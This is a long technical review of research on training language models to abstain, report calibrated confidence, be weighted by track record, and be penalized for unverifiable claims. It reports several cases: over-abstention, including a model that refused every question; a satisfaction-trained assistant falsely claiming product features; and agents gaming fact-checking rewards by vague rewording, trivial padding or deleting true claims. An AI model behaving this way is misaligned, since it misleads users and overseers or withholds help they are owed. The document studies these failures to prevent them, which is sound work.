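Training with the three-level reward lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20, compared with training for accuracy alone. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the accuracy-trained version answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

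Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With λ at 1, errors fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

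On harder competition mathematics, a larger model gave up more correct answers for each error it avoided as the penalty for errors rose. With no penalty, it got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and reduced correct answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut errors by another 3.5 points but reduced correct answers by about 25 points. That second increase is worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters about seven times as much as getting a correct answer.

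Each of these penalties needed its own trained model. When the researchers trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Kalai and colleagues had suggested that one model could perform best at every stated threshold. That remains possible in principle, but this attempt fell far short of it.

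### Abstaining too much

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the reward *r* for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. At *r* = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question, and neither of the two models tested abstained. The table shows the results for higher rewards on questions from medical entrance exams.

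| Model and abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, untrained | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite 2B, −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite 2B, 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite 2B, 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 4B, −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 4B, 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 4B, 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

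Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards for abstaining between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the results in their table are less encouraging. At 0.3, the smaller model stopped answering altogether, and the larger one lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided. At zero, the larger model made as many errors as before training and gave about 10 points fewer correct answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the smaller model's drop to no answers is far too large to be noise.

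Under such a reward, a model can even score highest by never answering. If 47% of its answers are right and it cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, it loses points on average by answering when each error subtracts 1 point. The penalty helps only to the extent that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model that is allowed to abstain can also get stuck abstaining during training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains that when nearly every sampled response is "I don't know", the responses earn the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to compare. Developers usually add a term that holds the model near its original behavior, but the paper finds that this term's pull weakens by the same factor as the reward signal. In the puzzle experiments, the model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early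 in training and later on 10%, while the model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

Training a model to abstain can also harm its performance on tasks it does well. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used an older method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it has failed. They applied it to questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training material, the model then abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. It had scored 83.0% before this training, and it scored 84.6% when trained with the three-level reward instead.

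*KARL* (2026) finds that methods that explicitly reward abstention still cause excessive refusals. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies AI search agents, sets a high reward for abstaining on questions where the agent would probably fail and a low one where it would probably succeed. It also adds a penalty if the agent starts to abstain on everything.

A model that abstains may still have the answer. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study by Google Research and the Technion in which these models had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Asking again can also help. Mohamadi and colleagues gave their lightly penalized model the same puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but errors rose as well.

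### How often current models abstain

The strongest models of late 2026 abstain much more than the earlier results suggest, though they differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

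Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% of the questions wrong and leaves about 10% unanswered or partly answered. The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, so by the same formula it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and leaves more than a third unanswered or partly answered.

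Which of the two is better depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

This is a large change in one year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often models err in everyday use.

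### Stating a confidence instead

Abstention reduces the model's confidence to a yes or no at a threshold that someone else chose. Suppose the agent in the battery case has a well-calibrated confidence of 56% in its lithium claim. With a threshold of 75%, it omits the claim, and the engineer, whose estimate stays near the original 30%, leaves the charging settings alone. But changing the settings was worthwhile at any probability above one in three. If no laboratory is available, the omission loses an expected gain of nearly $14,000. If the agent had stated 56%, the engineer could have applied the right threshold for this decision and a different one for the next.

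To train models to state such figures, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the usual reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out to

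*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Under the combined reward, as under the Brier score alone, the model does best to report its real confidence. Its average reward is then *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward that answer earns 0, while an honest 50% answer earns 0.25 on average. With some other proper scoring rules, a deliberate error could still score higher. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, the honest 50% answer would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for the deliberate error.

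Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence would often be incomplete. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Calibration error on HotpotQA | On six other question sets |
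|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% against 63.0% for training on correctness alone. On question sets the model had not trained on, RLCR halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but the remaining 21 points is still a large gap. If a model were overconfident by that much, answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right about 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues also describe the remaining error as often high in absolute terms.

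The excellent figure of 0.03 measures only calibration. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21 (lower is better), and giving every answer a confidence of 62% would have scored about 0.24. The stated confidences therefore helped to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but only modestly.

Mohamadi and colleagues used competition mathematics to compare their abstaining models with one trained in the style of RLCR. The two approaches tied when errors carried no penalty, and the abstaining models did better when errors were penalized. However, the abstaining approach needs a separate model for each penalty, while a single model that states its confidence can serve overseers with different stakes.

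### The model's doubts and the overseer's limits

A model can be nearly certain of something its overseer cannot check, so an instruction to leave out doubtful claims can be read in two ways. Under an *uncertainty rule*, the model drops claims it has low confidence in. Under a *checkability rule*, it drops claims this overseer cannot check, however confident it is. The table applies both rules to the battery report, using invented confidences and a 75% confidence threshold for the uncertainty rule.

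| Claim | Agent's confidence | Uncertainty rule | Checkability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium deposits on the anode | 56% | Drop | Drop |
| Too much water in the electrolyte | 40% | Drop | Drop |
| Derivation rules out the cooling system | 90% | Keep | Drop |
| At least 30 more cells will fail | 80% | Keep | Drop |
| Replacement cells will keep 90% capacity | 80% | Keep | Drop |
| Slower charging would have saved the cells | 60% | Drop | Drop |
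| The unlogged session gave the same result | 95% | Keep | Drop |

If these confidences are well calibrated, about five of the seven claims are true, but the checkability rule discards all seven. The report then contains only temperatures, serial numbers and dates, which the engineer could have read in the logs. The rule also makes the report's contents depend on who reads it. If the engineer had a laboratory, the report would include the claims about lithium and water, even though the agent's evidence for them would be the same.

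The checkability rule does have one advantage over the uncertainty rule. It does not rely on the agent's confidence being honest or accurate, which the engineer can't check for these seven claims. Under the uncertainty rule, an agent that was overconfident about its derivation would keep it in the report, and the engineer would have no way to notice. For an irreversible decision, an overseer might reasonably prefer the shorter report.

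An overseer can also impose the checkability rule by accident. In training, the *p* in the threshold formula is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct, which can be much lower than the probability that it is true. Suppose the agent is certain of a claim, but graders can confirm claims of that kind only 10% of the time and count the rest as errors. With *t* at 0.75, asserting the claim has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, so the agent learns to leave it out despite being certain.

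*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get models to drop the doubtful parts of a long answer without refusing the whole question. The researchers split each step of a model's reasoning into individual claims, searched the web for support, and labeled the step reliable or unreliable by the share of its claims that the results supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The researchers trained models to produce both the labels and the more careful answer.

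Averaged over five benchmarks, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a refusal scores zero. A version that could only answer or abstain scored 30.2, which is good evidence that a model writing long answers should make decisions claim by claim.

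But the labels depend only on the share of claims that the search results support, so a claim the results neither support nor contradict counts against a step as much as one they contradict. A model trained this way partly learns to predict which claims a web search will support. It may well drop a true claim that it has good grounds for, only because nobody has published it.

The other training methods used questions with answer keys, such as exam questions, logic puzzles and mathematics problems. None scored a model on a claim like the one about last winter's charging, so their results don't show whether a model's caution or stated confidence would be reliable for such claims.

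## Weighting claims by the model's track record

To discount a model's claims properly, an overseer needs to know how often such claims turn out false. The natural evidence is the model's track record, its accuracy on past claims that somebody eventually checked. People already judge specialists this way. Most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they can find out how the surgeon's earlier operations went. If the same approach works for models, an engineer could put a reasonable probability on the lithium claim without understanding the electrochemistry behind it.

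### Judging an expert without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two experts who disagree. He called a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so reading it often doesn't show the novice which expert to trust. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use, and each has a counterpart for the battery agent.

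| Evidence about an expert | Counterpart for the battery agent |
|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | The engineer can't follow the 90-page derivation, but can see whether the agent answers objections to it |
| Agreement from other experts | Other models reach the same diagnosis |
| Appraisals by third parties, including credentials | Benchmark scores and outside evaluations |
| Interests and biases | Training may have rewarded alarm |
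| Past track record | How the agent's earlier diagnoses turned out |

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this test, however many there are, because they would agree with him either way. Models trained on much the same text may partly fail it too.

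Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but someone who can't judge claims in a field seems unable to mark an expert's past answers in it. His solution was that whether someone can check a statement depends on their position. In 2000, ordinary people could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

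Repairs work the same way, since a novice who could not have chosen the right way to fix a broken air conditioner can still see that it now runs. Goldman added that such successes are hard to attribute to luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. A correct yes-or-no answer is much weaker evidence of skill.

The engineer will eventually be able to check the battery agent's two forecasts, as with a predicted eclipse, but will never be able to check its claim about last winter's charging. To judge that claim, the engineer can only look at the agent's record on other claims. Whether accuracy on those carries over to claims nobody can check is a separate empirical question.

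Goldman admitted that novices can only occasionally learn an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. Overseers of AI are better placed because one model may answer thousands of similar questions and a company can log every answer.

### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for turning such records into numbers. Analysts have since used it on problems such as nuclear safety and melting ice sheets, where people must make decisions before the relevant quantities can be measured. Experts first answer *calibration questions*, which are questions from their own field whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then uses each expert's performance to set how much weight that expert gets on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

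In the method that *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes, an expert usually gives three values for each quantity: those the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the intervals should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

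The first score, *statistical accuracy*, measures how far the results depart from those shares. With *M* calibration questions, let *sₖ* be the share of true values that landed in interval *k*, and *pₖ* the expected share. The analyst computes

*D* = 2*M* × Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

and compares it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy *C* is the probability of a value at least as large as *D*. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done this badly through bad luck alone.

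An expert could score well on *C* by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, *information*, therefore rewards concentrated answers. If interval *k* takes up a fraction *rₖ* of the whole plausible range for a question, the score for that question is

*I* = Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*),

which the analyst averages over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, and experts whose *C* is below a chosen cutoff get no weight. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

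Suppose the company asks three AI agents what percentage of capacity the replacement cells will retain after a year. It also asks them about ten older cell types for which it has unpublished test results. The table assumes that each agent's answers about the older cells earn the same information score as its answer about the replacement cells. The cutoff is 0.05.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
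|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values for the new cells | 50, 70, 90 | 70, 80, 90 | 87, 92, 97 |
| True values in each interval, older cells | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy (*C*) | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information (*I*) | 0.58 | 1.19 | 1.86 |
| Weight | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Probability that the new cells keep over 90% | 5% | 5% | 68% |

Agent C gives the most precise answers, but only four of the ten true values fell inside its ranges, which should have contained nine. Weighting the three agents equally gives a 26% chance that the new cells will keep more than 90% of their capacity. Cooke's weights lower that to 5% without any new evidence about the cells.

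The gap between A and B in statistical accuracy means much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who received these scores, 0.83 and 0.39, although their answers differed only in four middle values. They advise using the score to separate good calibration from bad, typically with a cutoff of 0.05, but not to rank the experts who pass. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of 530 human experts would fail at that cutoff.

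### Does it beat equal weighting?

An alternative is to weight all experts equally, which requires no calibration questions. Early comparisons favored Cooke's weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons used Cooke's own score to evaluate the results and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

Later studies addressed the second problem by setting the weights on some calibration questions and testing them on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review these studies and add their own. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time and found only a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for Cooke's weights. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded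 the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses come up heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, but leaving out one tail makes the first look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives that tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error. This is a fair objection to the test, though it also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

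Colson and Cooke instead used every possible set of 80% of the questions to set the weights, and the remaining 20% to test them.

| Test on held-out questions | Studies | Cooke's weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question left out | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all possible splits | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions to set weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, the same test with more studies | 49 | 42 |

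The combined score for Cooke's weights averaged 1.44 times that for equal weights in the 33 studies and 1.63 times in the 49. Across the 33, the ratio varied from 0.44 to about 7.5. Most of the benefit came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, equal weights had the higher average statistical accuracy, 0.54 against 0.43. Neither figure is bad, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, but an overseer whose main fear is overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

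The complaint about Cooke's own score still applies to these figures, and Cooke is an author of the two most recent tests. His weights also did better on a simpler measure, how close the forecast's median was to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the median of the weighted forecast was closer than that of the equally weighted one in 74% of their held-out predictions. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's weights did. However, most of that improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and combining them with equal weights. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, apparently on the same questions that had set the weights.

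There is better evidence that the differences between experts are real. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce only two or three such cases. They estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. This is the most important result for an overseer choosing between sources, because a track record that reflects only luck can't help them choose.

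In simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the optimized version of Cooke's method put almost all the weight on one or two experts. This works well if the panel includes a very good expert. Among the 49 studies, the average advantage was 2.1 times where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times elsewhere.

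### Panels of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied the idea to language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. Each model gave a probability for every option. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and tested them on the rest. Their formula is simpler than Cooke's and favors better-scoring models much less strongly. A model's weight is proportional to e^*S*, where *S* is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, the harder of their two question sets, the average scores of three commercial models imply weights of roughly 41%, 35% and 24%.

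| Seven models on MMLU-Pro | Correct | Wrong with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| One weight per model | 87.0% | 1.8% |
| Separate weights for each subject | 87.8% | 1.8% |

Weighting recovered nearly all the accuracy that equal weights had lost. It was no more accurate than the best model alone, but it made fewer confident errors. With only the three commercial models, which were closer in quality, weighting by subject improved on equal weights by two percentage points on MMLU-Pro and hardly at all on the easier set.

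These experiments show that models' records on some exam questions help in weighting their answers to other questions from the same exam, which is close to the best case for the method. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not generalize if the calibration questions are unlike the questions that matter. Most overseers also have only one model, while the experiments used seven. Cooke's method weights sources relative to one another, so a single source gets a weight of 100% however bad it is. An overseer with one model has to use the model's record to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

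### What to put in the record

For that purpose, the record needs to include the cases in which the model did *not* make the claim, as well as its past claims marked right or wrong. Suppose a laboratory has opened cells in 100 earlier investigations and found lithium deposits in 30. The agent had blamed lithium in 27 of those 30 cases and in 21 of the other 70. These counts give the 90% and 30% rates that the engineer needs for Bayes' rule, and they show that 27 of the agent's 48 lithium claims, or 56%, were right. But at a second site where lithium explains only 10% of failures, those rates imply that the agent's claim would be right only 25% of the time. An overseer who had recorded only the 48 claims would expect 56% there too.

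The overseer should also keep separate records for different types of claim. The agent's 12 confirmed claims should barely raise the overseer's trust in its diagnoses. Zheng and Zhang tested a version of this problem by adding artificial experts to a panel that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The panel got 84.7% of economics questions right when each expert had a single weight, and 88.9% when each had a separate weight for each subject. The form of the question may also matter. Hanea and Nane cite two studies suggesting that experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

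Narrower categories contain fewer cases each. With only five calibration questions per subject, using a separate weight for each subject did slightly worse than using a single overall weight (85.9% against 86.5%), but with 50 it did slightly better (87.4% against 86.8%). An overseer with only a handful of settled diagnoses should rely on the broader record until more are settled.

### How many cases are enough?

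If 15 of a model's 20 settled claims were right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 53% to 89%. With 150 right out of 200, it runs from 69% to 80%. For Cooke's method, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a typical one-day session, but that minimum allows for the experts' limited patience. Models don't tire, so the number of questions is limited by the supply of good ones with known answers.

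Claims whose errors are correlated provide less information about a model's reliability than the same number of independent claims. If 200 claims come from ten reports of 20 claims each, and the errors within a report have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 30 independent claims. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* finds a related problem in Cooke's statistical accuracy score, which penalizes even well-calibrated experts when the calibration questions depend on one another.

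Even a long track record predicts future performance only moderately well. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, picked its "superforecasters" after seasons of about nine months with over 100 questions each. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report that forecasters' rankings in one season correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44 with their rankings in the next. The correlation was lower, at 0.18 to 0.25, when rankings were based on earnings in prediction markets.

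The choice of questions can also distort a track record. The tournament gave forecasters who skipped a question the median score of their peers, so nobody could look good by avoiding hard questions. An overseer comparing two models should use a similar rule or ask both the same questions. The overseer, not the model, should also choose which claims to check, ideally at random.

### Claims that resolve late

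Forecasts create a less obvious distortion, because true and false ones can settle at different times. The claim that at least 30 more cells will fail within a year could come true in the fourth month, but it can't prove false until the year is over. The claim that the replacement cells will keep 90% of their capacity for a year could prove false early but can only be confirmed at the end. An overseer who counted only settled claims after six months would make a pessimistic agent look accurate and an optimistic one look inaccurate, whatever their skill.

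When the agent makes a claim, the overseer should record the claim's probability, its deadline and what would count as true. Once the deadline has passed, the overseer should score all claims with that deadline together. The overseer should also publish how many claims are still open and how many can never be resolved.

Some signs of forecasting skill are visible before outcomes are known. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who changed their estimates in large jumps tended to be less accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the jumps and the size of the errors. This finding is about people, so an overseer would have to test it on models before relying on it.

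### When the model changes

Developers often replace a model before its one-year forecasts come due. Goldman argued that if proven experts train others, one can plausibly infer that the trainees have comparable knowledge and methods, though he noted that some experts pass on their skill better than others. A new model version is a bit like a trainee, but the inference is weaker because a change in training can greatly alter error rates. The three-level reward in *TruthRL*, for example, more than halved a small model's share of wrong answers, and other changes could increase it.

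A reasonable compromise is to count the old version's record toward the new version's, but with less weight. Suppose the old version got 150 of 200 diagnoses right, and the overseer counts each old case as a tenth of a new one. The new version then starts with the equivalent of 15 right out of 20. If it gets 12 of its own first 20 right, its estimated accuracy is (15 + 12)/(20 + 20), or about 68%. The overseer chooses the weight by judging how much has changed between versions, and the old record matters less as new cases arrive.

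An overseer can also give the new version the old questions, which is hardly possible with a human successor. But the answers may have entered its training data, in which case the test measures memory. Cooke's method likewise requires that the experts not know the answers to the calibration questions. The battery company could draw good test questions from unpublished laboratory reports, provided nobody has given the reports to the developer or left them where the agent can read them.

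## Penalizing unverifiable claims in training

A track record helps an overseer decide how far to believe an existing model. An overseer who trains the model can also influence how often it makes claims that nobody can check. The training reward can penalize such claims as heavily as falsehoods, slightly, or not at all.

### The case for a penalty

If training doesn't penalize unverifiable claims and people like reading them, it will produce more of them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest item. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

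When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the item had the feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had not become much more confused about the truth, but that its statements matched its beliefs less closely.

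The model is small and old by 2026 standards, and few developers would now reward satisfaction alone, so the effect may not be the same size in current models. But the incentive will exist wherever graders prefer good news and cannot tell whether it is true.

### Three rules for the battery report

Suppose the reward is the share of claims that pass a check. The battery report then scores 12/20 = 0.60 if its seven open claims count as false, or 12/13 = 0.92 if they are excluded. Excluding them but subtracting a small fixed penalty for each, say 0.03, gives 0.71.

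The table shows how the score changes if the agent edits its report, whose one false claim is the date of the firmware update.

| Report | Open claims count as false | Open claims left out | Left out, minus 0.03 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All seven open claims deleted | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False claim reworded so that nobody can check it | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
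| False claim deleted | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 20 more correct serial numbers added | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Counting open claims as false teaches the agent to follow the checkability rule, because deleting all seven, including the true ones, raises its score by half.

Leaving unverifiable claims out of the score removes that pressure but lets the agent hide false claims by making them vague. The agent could replace "the firmware update was in March" with "a recent firmware update may have disturbed the charging". Nobody can refute the new sentence, so the score rises to 1.00. Deleting the false claim would raise the score just as much, so the agent has no reason under this rule to prefer the honest edit. If graders also like detailed answers, the vague sentence scores higher than deletion. With the fixed penalty, deletion scores slightly higher than rewording.

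All three rules reward the agent for copying more serial numbers from the logs, which is no help to the engineer.

A model may not find such shortcuts on its own. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and gives reasons for its choices. Their program tested each reason by reversing the choice and checking whether performance dropped. The score was an average over the stated reasons, so deleting one worthless reason out of *n* multiplies it by *n*/(*n* − 1). The agent stated fewer reasons when the researchers explained the scoring and told it to, but it did not start doing so through trial and error, even when the score dominated its objective. The researchers warn against taking much comfort from this, because each run had fewer than 20 rounds and the feedback never mentioned the number of reasons.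 Reinforcement learning runs for much longer and changes the model itself, and such shortcuts do appear in the training results below.

### How large the fixed penalty should be

Taken alone, the third rule still favors deleting every open claim, so some other part of the reward has to pay for useful ones. Many training rewards include a grade for helpfulness. Let *b* be the credit that a grader gives an open claim that looks useful. The grader cannot tell whether it is true, so true and false claims both earn *b*. Suppose a share *p* of these claims are true, and that a true one is worth *b* to the overseer while a false one does harm *h*. The average claim is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, but the reward pays *b*. The overpayment is

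*b* − [*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*] = (1 − *p*)(*b* + *h*),

which is the right size for the penalty. It depends on how often such claims are false and how much a false one costs.

If 70% of the claims are true and both *b* and *h* are 0.05, the penalty should be 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. The agent still gains 0.02 by including a useful claim, so it keeps the lithium diagnosis. If a false diagnosis did four times as much harm, the penalty should be 0.075. That is more than the 0.05 credit, so the agent would leave such claims out, which would be better for the overseer.

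A penalty set this way is right only on average. An agent that knew its firmware claim was false could reword it vaguely, gain 0.05 for apparent usefulness, lose 0.03 to the penalty, and still score 0.02 higher than if it had deleted the claim. The penalty prevents this only if graders give vague claims much less credit than specific ones. If the vague sentence earned 0.01, the agent would lose 0.02 by including it and would still gain 0.02 from the lithium claim.

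The overseer also has to estimate *p* from similar claims that someone has shown to be true or false, and keep updating the estimate, because the penalty changes which claims the model makes.

### When a search finds no evidence

None of the published methods below applies a separate penalty of this kind. Each uses a program to compare a model's long answers with documents, but they differ in what they do when the documents contain nothing about a claim.

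Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, treat the claim like a false one. Their method, first released in August 2025, uses VeriScore to extract the checkable claims from an answer and search the web for each. The main version of the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + 0.1 × *W*,

where *F* is the number of claims that the search results support and *T* is the number of all extracted claims. *W* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and otherwise 0. A claim without evidence raises *T* but not *F*, exactly as a refuted claim does. The added 1 in the denominator gives some protection against very short answers: one supported claim out of one earns 0.50, while 50 out of 50 earn 0.98.

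The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
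| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version rewarded for support and detail had the best factual scores but the worst answers. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model called him an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Including the judge's preference in the reward largely fixed this, and lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with rewarding support alone.

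*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) does not penalize claims for lacking evidence. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if a verifier finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims.

With this reward, the average share of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. When Tong Chen and colleagues used VeriScore as the reward instead, 40.6% of claims were incorrect and the AlpacaEval score dropped to 42.2.

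The model probably dropped so many unsupported claims, even though training penalized only contradictions, because an answer with even one contradiction gets no reward. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 60% of the time, so the model does better to leave out doubtful claims. It has no such incentive to leave out a claim that no document could contradict, such as the one about last winter's charging. The experiments show little about such claims because they used prompts for which a search had found at least three documents.

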